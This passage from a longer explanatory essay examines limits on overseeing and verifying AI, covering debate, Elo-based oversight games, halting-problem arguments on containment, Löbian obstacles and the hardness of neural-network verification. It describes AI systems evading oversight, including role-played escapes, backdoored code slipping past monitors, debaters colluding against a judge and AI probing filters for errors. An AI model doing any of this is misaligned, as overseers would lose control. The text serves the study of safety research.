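4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7. The prover's expression gives 91, and so does the original formula, so the verifier accepts.

Now suppose the prover falsely claims that the total is 10. The true expression, 5x + 2, would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 6x + 2. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false expression matches the true one for at most one of the 1,000 possible choices of x. After any other choice, the prover has to defend a new false claim. The same happens with y, and the verifier can check the last claim alone. The chance that the false total is accepted is at most 2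 in 1,000.

The verifier could easily add up four terms without help. With 100 variables, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) terms, but the method would need only 100 rounds. If the verifier chose from a million numbers and the formula was still linear in each variable, a lie would succeed at most 0.01% of the time.

In 1990 Adi Shamir built on this method to prove that a fast verifier can check the answer to any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This includes problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The less capable party therefore doesn't always lose, since even an arbitrarily intelligent prover has almost no chance of getting a false claim accepted.

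But the guarantee depends on several assumptions. The claim must have an exact mathematical form, as "this sum equals 9" does, and nobody has found one for "this plan is good for people". The prover must be unable to foresee the verifier's random choices or to influence the result except through its answers. The verifier's program must also be correct.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for checking claims that are harder to formalise. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides who wins. They hoped that a false answer would have a weak point, which the opponent would find and explain to the judge.

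Suppose one system says that 1,024 payments in an account book add up to £1 million, and its opponent says they do not. The first system must give a subtotal for each half of the book. The judge checks that the two subtotals add up to £1 million, and the opponent says which of them is wrong. The first system then divides that half in two, and the process repeats. After ten rounds only one payment is in dispute, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the judge can settle the argument by doing ten additions and looking up that payment.

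This works if the opponent can find the error and wants to expose it, and if the judge can settle the final point. Two superintelligences might instead cooperate against the judge. Engels and colleagues mention this risk and add that some positions may be easier to argue for, whether or not they are true. Many disputes also don't narrow as neatly as the one about the account book. For example, there may be no single fact that settles whether a new institution would make people happier.

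Finding the error could also take far more work than hiding it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in 2023 with forms of debate in which an honest system needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with vastly more. But their guarantee applies only to problems that people can break down into steps the judge can check.

### Oversight games between unequal models

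Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight depends on the difference in ability between the two sides. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

If the opponent is rated 400 points higher, p = 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%. If the gap is 800 points, p = 1/101, or about 1%. These figures apply to a symmetric contest like chess, in which both players have the same task and the ratings measure skill at it.

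Overseeing and defeating oversight are different tasks, so the researchers gave each language model a separate rating for each task in every game. They compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. A 400-point gap in general ability could therefore correspond to a larger or smaller gap in a particular game.

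| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, identify one hidden enemy through discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that makes a program give a wrong output | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping over five simulated months | 9.4% |

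The researchers calculated these rates from trends fitted to the games, allowing the overseer to use a chain of intermediate AI supervisors where this helped. A judge in the debate game would be right 50% of the time by picking answers at random, so the much higher figure for debate is less impressive than it looks beside the others.

Greater ability did not always favour the side trying to defeat oversight. In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. On another set of questions, ability made little difference on either side. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers won more often, but mainly because more of their hidden faults worked. Their working faults were no more likely to get past the overseer than those of less capable attackers.

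The games differ greatly from controlling a superintelligence. The researchers instructed the models to deceive, the hidden faults were often obvious to humans, and the models only role-played an escape. The calculated rates also assume that the fitted trends continue. The success rates fall further as the capability gap widens, but they would stop falling in any game where extra ability eventually stops mattering, as in Counting-to-21. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for oversight games that favour the overseer from the start and in which the overseer gains more from extra ability than its opponent does.

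A high success rate may not be enough if people must rely on it repeatedly. Suppose each round of oversight has an independent 1% chance of failure, and a single failure means losing control permanently. The chance of still being in control after n rounds is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below one half at the 69th round. Reducing the failure rate to one in a million would raise that to about 693,000 rounds. People could also keep control for longer by running such risks less often.

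## Does the halting problem prove that containment is impossible?

Small failure rates would not add up if overseers had a check that never failed. The ideal check would be a program that could determine, before any other program was run, whether that program would harm people. No program can do this in every case. The proof takes only a few lines and builds on a result about a simpler question, whether a program ever stops.

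### The halting problem

A program halts if it finishes after a finite number of steps. A program that counts down from ten to zero halts, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number forever does not. Other programs are harder to classify. For example, a program might check each even number from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem dating from 1742, is false. Watching the program could show that it halts, but could never show that it runs forever, because even after a year it might stop the next day.

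In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this question for all programs. Suppose someone had written a program Halt(P, I) that always finishes and correctly reports whether program P halts on input I. A program is a piece of text, so it can also serve as an input. A programmer could then use Halt to write another program, Contrary, which takes any program P and does two things:

1. It works out Halt(P, P), which is whether P halts when its input is its own text.
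2. If the answer is yes, it loops forever. If the answer is no, it stops.

When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if Halt predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halt predicts that it will loop forever. Halt is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

For every proposed checker, the proof constructs a program that the checker gets wrong. A different checker may get the same program right, and the proof does not produce a program that nobody can understand.

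### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result beyond halting. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have the property and others lack it, it is undecidable. One example is whether a password checker accepts exactly one password.

The proof shows that anyone who could always tell whether a program has a certain property, such as printing "yes" at some point, could solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program T halts on an input I, they could write a new program that first runs T on I, without showing the results, and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" only if T halts, so knowing whether it will print "yes" tells them whether T halts. For other properties, the second step changes but the reasoning stays the same.

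Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, emphasises two limits of the theorem. The theorem rules out a program that gives the right answer about every program, but people may still find the answer for a particular one. It also covers only what a program computes, not how it computes it, so a checker can still easily count the lines in a program's code.

### From halting to harm

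Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied the same trick to dangerous AI. They published a revised version in a journal as *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They assume a best case in which someone has already defined harm precisely. R is the AI's program and D is its input, which may be as complex as the state of the world. The argument uses three functions:

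- **Harm(R, D)** returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it would not. It must find this out without causing the harm.
- **Control(R, D)** calls Harm. It blocks R if the answer is TRUE and lets R run if the answer is FALSE.
- **HaltHarm(T, I)** runs program T on input I. When T has finished, it runs HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

The proof then runs:

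1. Suppose that Harm exists and always gives the right answer.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so T itself cannot harm anyone.
3. If T halts on I, HaltHarm reaches its second line and harms people. If T never halts, HaltHarm never reaches that line.
4. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is therefore TRUE exactly when T halts on I.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm does not exist.

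Control cannot exist either, because its decisions would reveal Harm's answers.

HaltHarm is not a superintelligence, so Alfonseca and colleagues also need to assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that its programming language includes an operation that harms humans. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

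Alfonseca and colleagues use "containable" in an unusual sense. They call a superintelligence containable if some control strategy both stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A sealed box with no outputs would not qualify, because it also blocks harmless actions. The theorem therefore rules out a strategy that always judges correctly which actions to block, but it doesn't settle how securely people can confine a superintelligence. A developer who accepts blocking some harmless actions has an easier problem.

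### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, mainly objects that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

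This is a good reply when both the program and its input are fixed. But whether a particular program does harm can still be undecidable if its input varies. HaltHarm is one short program, and no checker can determine, for every T and I it might be given, whether it will do harm. The same might be true of a superintelligence that ran any program it received and acted on the results.

The extra assumption Alfonseca and colleagues make doesn't rule out a system that can run any program and can do harm, but never makes the harm depend on whether some arbitrary program halts. For example, if a website lets students run their own code, but isolates that code and only displays what it prints, its engineers can show without solving the halting problem that the code will never send an email. CSER adds that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines at all. A complete ban would make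 AI assistants much less useful, since they now routinely write and run code, but isolating the code would restrict them less.

CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences and regards this as a great potential source of risk, but argues that this risk does not follow from the theorem.

The proof doesn't depend on intelligence either, and it applies just as well to programs for an ordinary phone. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety, and that these people are still confident, for practical purposes, that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence, but concede that computability theory cannot settle this.

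Fox raises a more technical objection to Alfonseca and colleagues, who also use Rice's theorem to argue that people may be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox replies that intelligence probably depends partly on speed, which Rice's theorem does not cover. A chatbot that took a year to answer each question would seem much less intelligent. Fox argues that containment may also depend on how a program runs, since a program could briefly write a secret into memory that someone else can read, even if the secret never appears in its output. This is a fair criticism of relying on Rice's theorem, but it does not affect the HaltHarm proof, which derives its result about harm directly from the halting problem.

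### Building from parts that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They call an AI aligned if a judge program would approve every output it gives. They argue that developers should therefore build systems from parts already proved aligned, using only operations that preserve alignment, rather than try to check arbitrary systems.

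A small example shows how this can cover infinitely many systems. Suppose an output is acceptable if it lies between 0 and 1, as a probability must. Squaring a number in that range gives another number in the range, and so does subtracting it from 1 or averaging it with a second number in the range. Any finite combination of these three operations, such as 1 − (x² + y)/2, must therefore stay in the range. This covers infinitely many combinations without anyone having to inspect them one by one.

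For more interesting properties, the difficult part is proving that combining programs preserves them. A program that reads private files and one that sends emails may each be harmless alone, but together they could leak the files.

Melo and colleagues also recommend systems that always halt. A standard neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations for each input. If the input is L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2^L inputs and have the judge examine each output. Alignment is then decidable, but the check is hopelessly slow, because even a 40-character input, at eight bits per character, allows 2³²⁰ possibilities, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶. Melo and colleagues stress that halting doesn't make a system aligned. It only ensures that a computer could determine whether the system is aligned.

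Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this works only for one fixed system at a time, and that a proof about the current version may not cover the system after it modifies itself. Developers could require a new proof for each version, but this would work only if the system could not install a version without one.

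### Setting a time limit

Developers can also avoid undecidability by asking only what a program will do within a limited period. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who decides whether to run programs written by an AI assistant. One rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. No gatekeeper can determine for every program whether it will *ever* open the safe, but the gatekeeper can find out whether any given program will open it within 1,000 steps by running it in isolation for that long.

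The limit must apply to the real run as well as to the test. Otherwise, a program that waits 1,001 steps and then opens the safe would pass a 1,000-step test. Pérez-Acle tested a program that opens the safe if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. It passed every test, with limits from ten to a million steps. If the computer stops each program at the limit, the program can't open the safe later.

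Developers already limit language models in this way, by stopping them after a certain amount of text. Melo and colleagues point out that the guarantee no longer holds if the model runs in a loop, as in an agent that keeps calling the model until a task is finished. They suggest a counter that limits the whole loop.

The most obvious drawback is that the system cannot do tasks that take longer than the limit. Checking can also be slow. Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, any checker that is always right must run for nearly as long as the limit. If a checker needed only a small part of that time, a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicted, all within the limit. For an AI that works for a month, the check could therefore take another month on the same hardware, and it would cover only one possible set of inputs. Finally, the program's actions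 can still have effects after the limit stops it, so an email it sends in the first minute may do harm a year later.

### Refusing whatever lacks a proof

A sound but incomplete filter also avoids the problem, because it approves a program only when it can prove the program safe. For example, if programs cannot create new instructions while running, the filter could approve every program that does not contain the instruction to open the safe. But it would refuse a program that contains the instruction only in the line "if 1 = 2, open the safe", even though that program never opens the safe.

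A better filter would recognise that 1 never equals 2, but every sound filter misses some safe programs. Pérez-Acle's proof uses a program that checks whether the filter approves it and opens the safe only if it does. A sound filter never approves an unsafe program, so it can't approve this one. The program therefore never opens the safe, which makes it a safe program that the filter misses. It is only slightly longer than the filter, because it consists of a copy of the filter and a few fixed instructions. The designers could add it to the list of approved programs, but the same construction would then produce another safe program that the new filter misses.

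Melo and colleagues describe a filter that checks an AI's outputs instead of its code. A judge program examines each output, and if it rejects one, the system gives a harmless standard reply, such as a voice assistant saying that it can't help. This guarantees alignment as they define it, provided the AI always halts, since otherwise the judge might wait forever for an output. The filter makes the system slower, because the judge has to run every time, and less accurate, because the standard reply sometimes replaces a useful answer. They say the main difficulty is writing the judge.

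In the journal article, Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods have made progress on other incomputable problems. They say that in the best case people would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. The preprint did not include this concession, which greatly weakens the claim in the title because, for many purposes, containing a system with a tiny rate of error is enough.

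How reassuring this is depends on the type of error. A sound filter errs only by refusing safe programs. An unsound filter can approve unsafe ones, and even with a very low average error rate it could offer little protection against an AI that searches for its mistakes, as opponents trained against KataGo did. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction comes mainly from programs designed to defeat the checker and seldom from typical programs.

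### The forty unsolved machines

To show how hard containment would be in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues compare it with a problem about Turing machines, which are very simple theoretical computers. A Turing machine moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Its complete program is a small table that specifies what to do for each combination of current state and symbol read, so a machine with five states and two symbols has a table of ten entries. Of all the machines with a given number of states that halt when started on a blank tape, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most 1s.

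In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that writes 4,098 ones and halts after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that no five-state machine does better required showing which of the others never halt. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had solved the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state values. The 2016 preprint reports that about 40 machines were still unresolved, and the journal article repeats this.

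An online group proved them in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which covers 181,385,789 machines, enough to represent all of the roughly 17 trillion possible tables. The group wrote a series of programs that each examine a machine and return HALT, NONHALT or, instead of guessing, UNKNOWN. The first program, which looks for repeating patterns, settled about 97% of the machines. Every program returned UNKNOWN for thirteen machines, and each of these needed its own proof. One of them enters a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have discovered this by running it step by step. Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the whole argument.

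Most proofs that a machine never halts use the same idea. Imagine a program that starts at 0, keeps adding 2 and stops if it reaches 7. It will never stop, because 0 is even, adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, and 7 is odd. In general, the filter searches for a set of situations that includes the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts. People can use the same reasoning to prove that a program will never open a safe.

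The result also provides an exact time limit. If a five-state machine starts on a blank tape and is still running after 47,176,870 steps, it will never halt. A modern computer can easily run a machine for that long, so we can now decide whether any of these machines halts. But nobody could be sure the limit was right until the group had dealt with every machine.

The general problem remains undecidable, because no single program can calculate the right limit for every number of states. Six states may already be too many. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed the six-state value as unsolved in November 2026. One obstacle is a machine called Antihydra, whose behaviour corresponds to a sequence of numbers starting with 8. An even number x is followed by 3x/2 and an odd one by (3x − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40. Antihydra halts only if the sequence at some point has produced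 more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. This almost certainly never happens, but Blanchard and colleagues expect a proof to be extremely hard. A 25-state machine can test Goldbach's conjecture.

The five-state case shows that an unsolved problem is not necessarily unsolvable, but also that certainty can take a lot of work. Hundreds of people joined the discussions over two years, even though the programs they studied had only ten instructions. Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence would be harder to analyse than a busy beaver. That may well be true, but size alone does not make a program hard to analyse, since a program with a million instructions and no loops or jumps obviously halts.

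Antihydra also counts somewhat against CSER's claim that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Nobody designed it to be difficult, and it turned up in a systematic search through small machines. Such cases are rare, though, since of about 33 billion six-state machines in the search, roughly 1,214 remained unresolved in 2025, or one in 27 million.

### Systems that nobody built for proof

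No universal harm-checker exists, but how much this matters depends on how people build a system. Engineers who choose a design because they can prove something about it need a proof only for that design. Most AI developers today do not work this way. Training sets billions of numbers in a neural network, and nobody chooses those numbers to make a proof easier. To be certain about such an opaque system after training, a developer would want a tool that works on any program. The theorem rules out a tool that always succeeds, and a conservative filter might reject almost every such system.

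A neural network always halts when computing a single answer, so undecidability is a smaller obstacle to checking that answer than the number of possible inputs and the lack of an exact definition of harm. Undecidability matters more when the network runs in an open-ended loop or writes programs for other computers to run.

Even then, the gatekeeper does not have to classify every program. Pérez-Acle points out that a checkable list is enough if it contains everything the gatekeeper must allow and nothing it must refuse. The gatekeeper can also require the AI to supply a checkable proof with each program. If the AI cannot, the gatekeeper can ask for a simpler program that does the same job.

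## What limits do logic and complexity place on proving an AI safe?

A gatekeeper who demands a proof with every program has to rely on whoever or whatever checks the proof. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) bases the unverifiability argument on this dependence.

Yampolskiy sorts verifiers by what they check, what they are and what special properties they have. They may check mathematical proofs, software, scientific theories, or how an AI behaves in situations its designers did not foresee. A verifier may be a single mathematician, the mathematical community, a program, a person helped by a program, or a superintelligence. The special kinds include probabilistic verifiers, whose confidence level rises as they examine more of a proof, and self-verifiers, which check their own accuracy.

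People and programs make different mistakes. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. Programs can keep checking for much longer than people and are very good at detecting a wrong deduction, but they are worse at detecting that an argument as a whole makes no sense.

### Who checks the checker?

Any verifier could be wrong, so a second one should check it and a third should check the second, but eventually there are no verifiers left. A verifier that checks itself doesn't help, because it may contain an error that makes it report that it is correct. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can be 100% certain about any proof or program, and that AI is therefore unverifiable.

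The regress rules out absolute certainty about the multiplication table as much as about a superintelligence, so it gives no special reason to worry about AI. Yampolskiy also concedes that probabilistic methods should provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

In practice, a small checker can end the regress. In a formal proof, every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a few fixed rules, so a program can check it by comparing patterns of symbols. The core of HOL Light, a well-known checker, is only about 400 lines of code, and many experts have read it. Inspecting the core is worth a lot of effort because it checks every proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

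People can write a second checker independently. If each checker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of accepting a particular bad proof, and their faults are unrelated, the chance that both accept it is 1 in 100 million. The real chance is probably higher, because two programmers may share a misunderstanding.

The proof checker is part of the trusted base, which is everything a safety proof assumes to be correct without proving it. The trusted base usually includes the hardware and the specification too. Even a perfect checker will accept a valid proof that an AI meets the wrong specification.

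### What a system cannot prove about itself

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for proving statements, with proofs that a program can check. The theorems apply to any formal system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. The first is that such a system can neither prove nor refute some statements. The second is that it cannot prove its own consistency.

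For the first theorem, Gödel constructed a statement G that is equivalent to "F does not prove G". Gumbau Mezquita gives the standard argument:

- If F proved G, F could also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof is simple arithmetic. But G is equivalent to there being no such proof, so F would contradict itself.
- If F refuted G, it would prove that a proof of G exists, although none does. Gödel excluded this by assuming slightly more than consistency, and a modified version of G makes the extra assumption unnecessary.

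Some true statements about safety may therefore have no proof from a given set of axioms. The theorem doesn't imply that the statement an engineer needs to prove is one of them.

Löb's theorem concerns a system's trust in its own proofs. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it, if F proves "if F proves X, then X", then F proves X. This follows from Gödel's second theorem:

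1. Suppose F proves "if F proves X, then X".
2. Add "not X" to the axioms of F. The enlarged system can then prove that F does not prove X.
3. If F does not prove X, adding "not X" cannot cause a contradiction. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So adding "not X" does cause a contradiction, which means that F proves X.

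A consistent system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. If it could, it would also prove "0 = 1", which would make it inconsistent.

### Trusting a successor

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that searches for proofs about its own code and rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will bring more expected reward than continuing to search. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that an agent's proofs about its environment depend on assumed prior probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical estimates. This objection is fair for claims about the outside world, but less so for claims about the code itself, such as the claim that it never writes to a certain part of memory.

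Löb's theorem also limits what an AI can prove about a successor that uses the same axioms. Suppose a robot acts only after proving that an action is safe, and wants to build a faster robot that follows the same rule with the same axioms. There would be little point in building the new robot if the first had to work out its every action in advance, so the first needs the general principle that if the axioms prove an action safe, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, the first robot can prove this principle for a particular action only if it can already prove that action safe.

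Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013, and it became known as the Löbian obstacle. *Tiling Agents* uses "tiling" to describe an agent creating a similar or slightly better agent, which then does the same.

A robot can often prove that a successor with weaker axioms is reliable, but each generation can prove less than the last. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes an earlier partial answer by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and no agent's power of proof falls below a set level. The paper also suggests letting the successor think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. A reader's comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a forum post about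 tiling, similarly proposes keeping one level of the learning algorithm fixed while the AI it produces becomes very powerful.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proves that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning. For example, the usual axiom that whatever an agent knows is true has exactly the form of the premise in Löb's theorem. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem.

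Another option is for an agent to reason with probabilities, because Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some positive results for such agents. In the paper, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance.

Their first result is about an agent that chooses its entire policy at once. They assume its expected reward depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that looks identical from outside but modifies nothing. For example, a robot could pretend to use a soldering iron on its own circuits and then act as if it had. Both policies earn the same expected reward, so the agent never has a positive reason to modify itself.

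Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a decision it could not predict. An agent that decides one step at a time may have a good reason to modify itself. For example, suppose it must press a button twice, with its memory erased in between. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red now and misses the $10. The second result therefore assumes that such coordination problems do not arise.

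The results are still far from practical use. They are also about stability, which is good only if the agent was safe to begin with.

### Sound, complete and fast

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no verifier for a sufficiently general AI can be sound, complete and tractable. A tractable verifier is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The argument has two parts:

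- **One fixed, finite system:** An exhaustive search will always settle whether the system is safe, but it may take impossibly long. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ positions, so a computer examining a billion positions a second would need about 3 × 10²⁷ years.
- **All finite systems:** No program can decide which statements are true of every finite structure, however long it runs. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved this in 1950. A complete run of a program that halts can be written as a finite table, so "this table is not a complete run of program M" is true of every finite table only if M never halts. Deciding all such statements would solve the halting problem.

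The first part relies on a widely believed but unproved assumption about computing. It describes how the work can grow across a whole family of problems, but a particular problem in that family may still be easy. For example, a one-line proof shows that a bishop always stays on squares of the same colour, without searching 10⁴⁴ positions. The second part matters only to someone who needs one method for every possible system. Engineers can also give up completeness, as sound filters do by rejecting some safe systems.

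Gumbau Mezquita then considers a system that rewrites itself by a fixed rule. Under certain conditions, no program can determine, for every starting program, whether the rewritten version will have the same status, safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if people know the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. A safety certificate could then last only if the system had stopped changing what it computes.

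The theorem does not support that conclusion, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, the property is giving an answer to every input, and the rewrite leaves a program that can answer only the input 0, so no rewritten program has the property. Anyone who knows that the current version has the property can therefore always correctly predict that the next version will not. Only the question of whether the current version has the property is undecidable. The conclusion holds for some other rewriting rules, such as one that removes the property only if some arbitrary program halts.

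The paper also classifies any system that has stopped changing as "narrow". But an ordinary computer can run any program without altering its circuits, so a fixed system can still be very general.

### A chain of supervisors

Developers might use a second AI to supervise the first and a third to supervise the second. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this fails whether the supervisors are weak or strong. A weak supervisor observes only a limited range of behaviour, so a system can pass every check and still misbehave on a single input outside that range. A supervisor strong enough to avoid this would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor, so the last supervisor in a chain of any length would be unchecked.

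The argument about weak supervisors assumes that they judge a system only by its behaviour on a limited set of inputs. A supervisor that can read the program may cover infinitely many inputs with one proof, such as a proof that counting up in twos from 0 never reaches 7. The argument about strong supervisors assumes that each one also rewrites itself. A 400-line proof checker does not rewrite itself, and it can be much less intelligent than the AI whose proofs it checks, so the chain of supervisors can end with it.

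Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can in principle verify any one fixed, finite system. This is enough to make lasting safety possible. Developers could verify the first version of an AI and put it behind a gate that it cannot bypass. The gate would let a new version run only after a checker had accepted a proof that the version is safe and will also stay behind the gate. The second version would then be safe, and so would every later one, even if nobody had predicted what they would be.

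Gumbau Mezquita objects that the repeated check in this kind of arrangement has no general guarantee of success. The arrangement doesn't need one, because the old version keeps running if the checker receives no valid proof. Löb's theorem is also less of an obstacle, because the checker can use stronger axioms than the system it checks, though people then have to trust those axioms.

The paper is right that the system must wait during each check and must give up safe improvements that nobody can prove safe. If a new version starts running before its check has finished, it can do harm in the meantime. Competition would tempt developers to start new versions early.

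### Safe, trusted and as capable as a human

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI can have all three of the qualities in their title. They define them as follows:

- A system is **safe** if it never makes a false claim. It may always answer "don't know".
- It is **trusted** if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an **artificial general intelligence** (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

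In the simplest version of the proof, a system A judges whether programs always halt. A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Someone could then write a program that runs A on the program's own text. If A answers that the program halts, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops at once.

If A answered "it halts", the program would loop and A's claim would be false. If A is safe, it therefore never gives that answer, so the program halts. Anyone who trusts A can prove this by the same reasoning. But A cannot give the correct answer, so it is not an AGI by the definition above.

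The construction is close to Turing's, but the human's proof starts from a new assumption, that A never makes a false claim. A could follow the same reasoning, but announcing the conclusion would make it false. The same can happen to people. Suppose a lamp will go out if Alice says it will stay on, and will otherwise stay on. Bob, who knows that Alice never says anything false, can correctly say that it will stay on, but Alice can't. This does not make Alice less intelligent than Bob. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to show that human reasoning is superior.

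Defining safety as never making a false claim is also odd, because a system could meet that definition while giving correct instructions for making nerve gas, and fail it by getting a composer's birthday wrong. The version that Panigrahy and Sharan published at FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing, is titled *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. It replaces "safety" with "accuracy" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which makes the claim much clearer.

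Accuracy in this sense is very close to soundness, so the result is most relevant to AI systems that check other programs. Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state. A trusted, accurate checker that always finishes and never enters such a state itself must fail to certify some program that people can prove harmless. As with the safe programs that a sound filter misses, this failure reduces usefulness but not safety. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

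### Why checking a neural network can take so long

Even when a proof exists, finding it may take too long. Many neural networks are made of ReLU units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get a number z, and outputs max(0, z). The unit is on if z is positive and off otherwise. If it is known which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a standard method can quickly determine whether any allowed input violates the property being checked.

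The difficulty comes from units that are on for some allowed inputs and off for others. Each such unit can double the number of cases to check, so n units give up to 2ⁿ cases. Thirty units can give about a billion cases, and 300 can give about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nearly all experts believe no such fast method exists, though nobody has proved it.

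Network checking is in NP because the on-or-off state of every unit is enough to check a "yes" quickly. To show that it is as hard as anything in NP, one can translate a known NP-complete puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "a or not-b or c", is true. Let each variable be an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true):

- For the clause "a or not-b or c", one unit computes max(0, 1 − a − (1 − b) − c). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false.
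- For each variable, two units compute max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1). This is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it rules out half-true values.

Some input makes all these quantities zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always quickly tell whether such an input exists would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

Yao uses a similar translation to argue that verifying capable AI is intractable. In that proof, a puzzle with m variables can produce a system that fails on only one input in 2ᵐ, or about one in 10³⁰ when m is 100. The theorem therefore covers only extremely small failure rates. The paper's summary extends it to any practical threshold, such as one error in a million, but a few million random tests would usually reveal a failure rate that high.

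Yao also argues that worst cases matter more for AI than for ordinary software because a capable system will seek out edge cases. This is a good reason to worry about rare bad inputs. But the hardness theorem is about which networks are hard to check, and a network that searches cleverly for loopholes need not be hard to check.

### What current verifiers can handle

Good verifiers avoid most of the 2ⁿ cases by calculating limits on what each unit can do. Suppose 50 undetermined units can each change an output by at most 0.01. Together they can change it by at most 0.5, so if the output is at least 1 away from violating the property, the verifier can skip all 2⁵⁰ cases. It splits a unit into its two cases only when the limits are too loose to prove the property.

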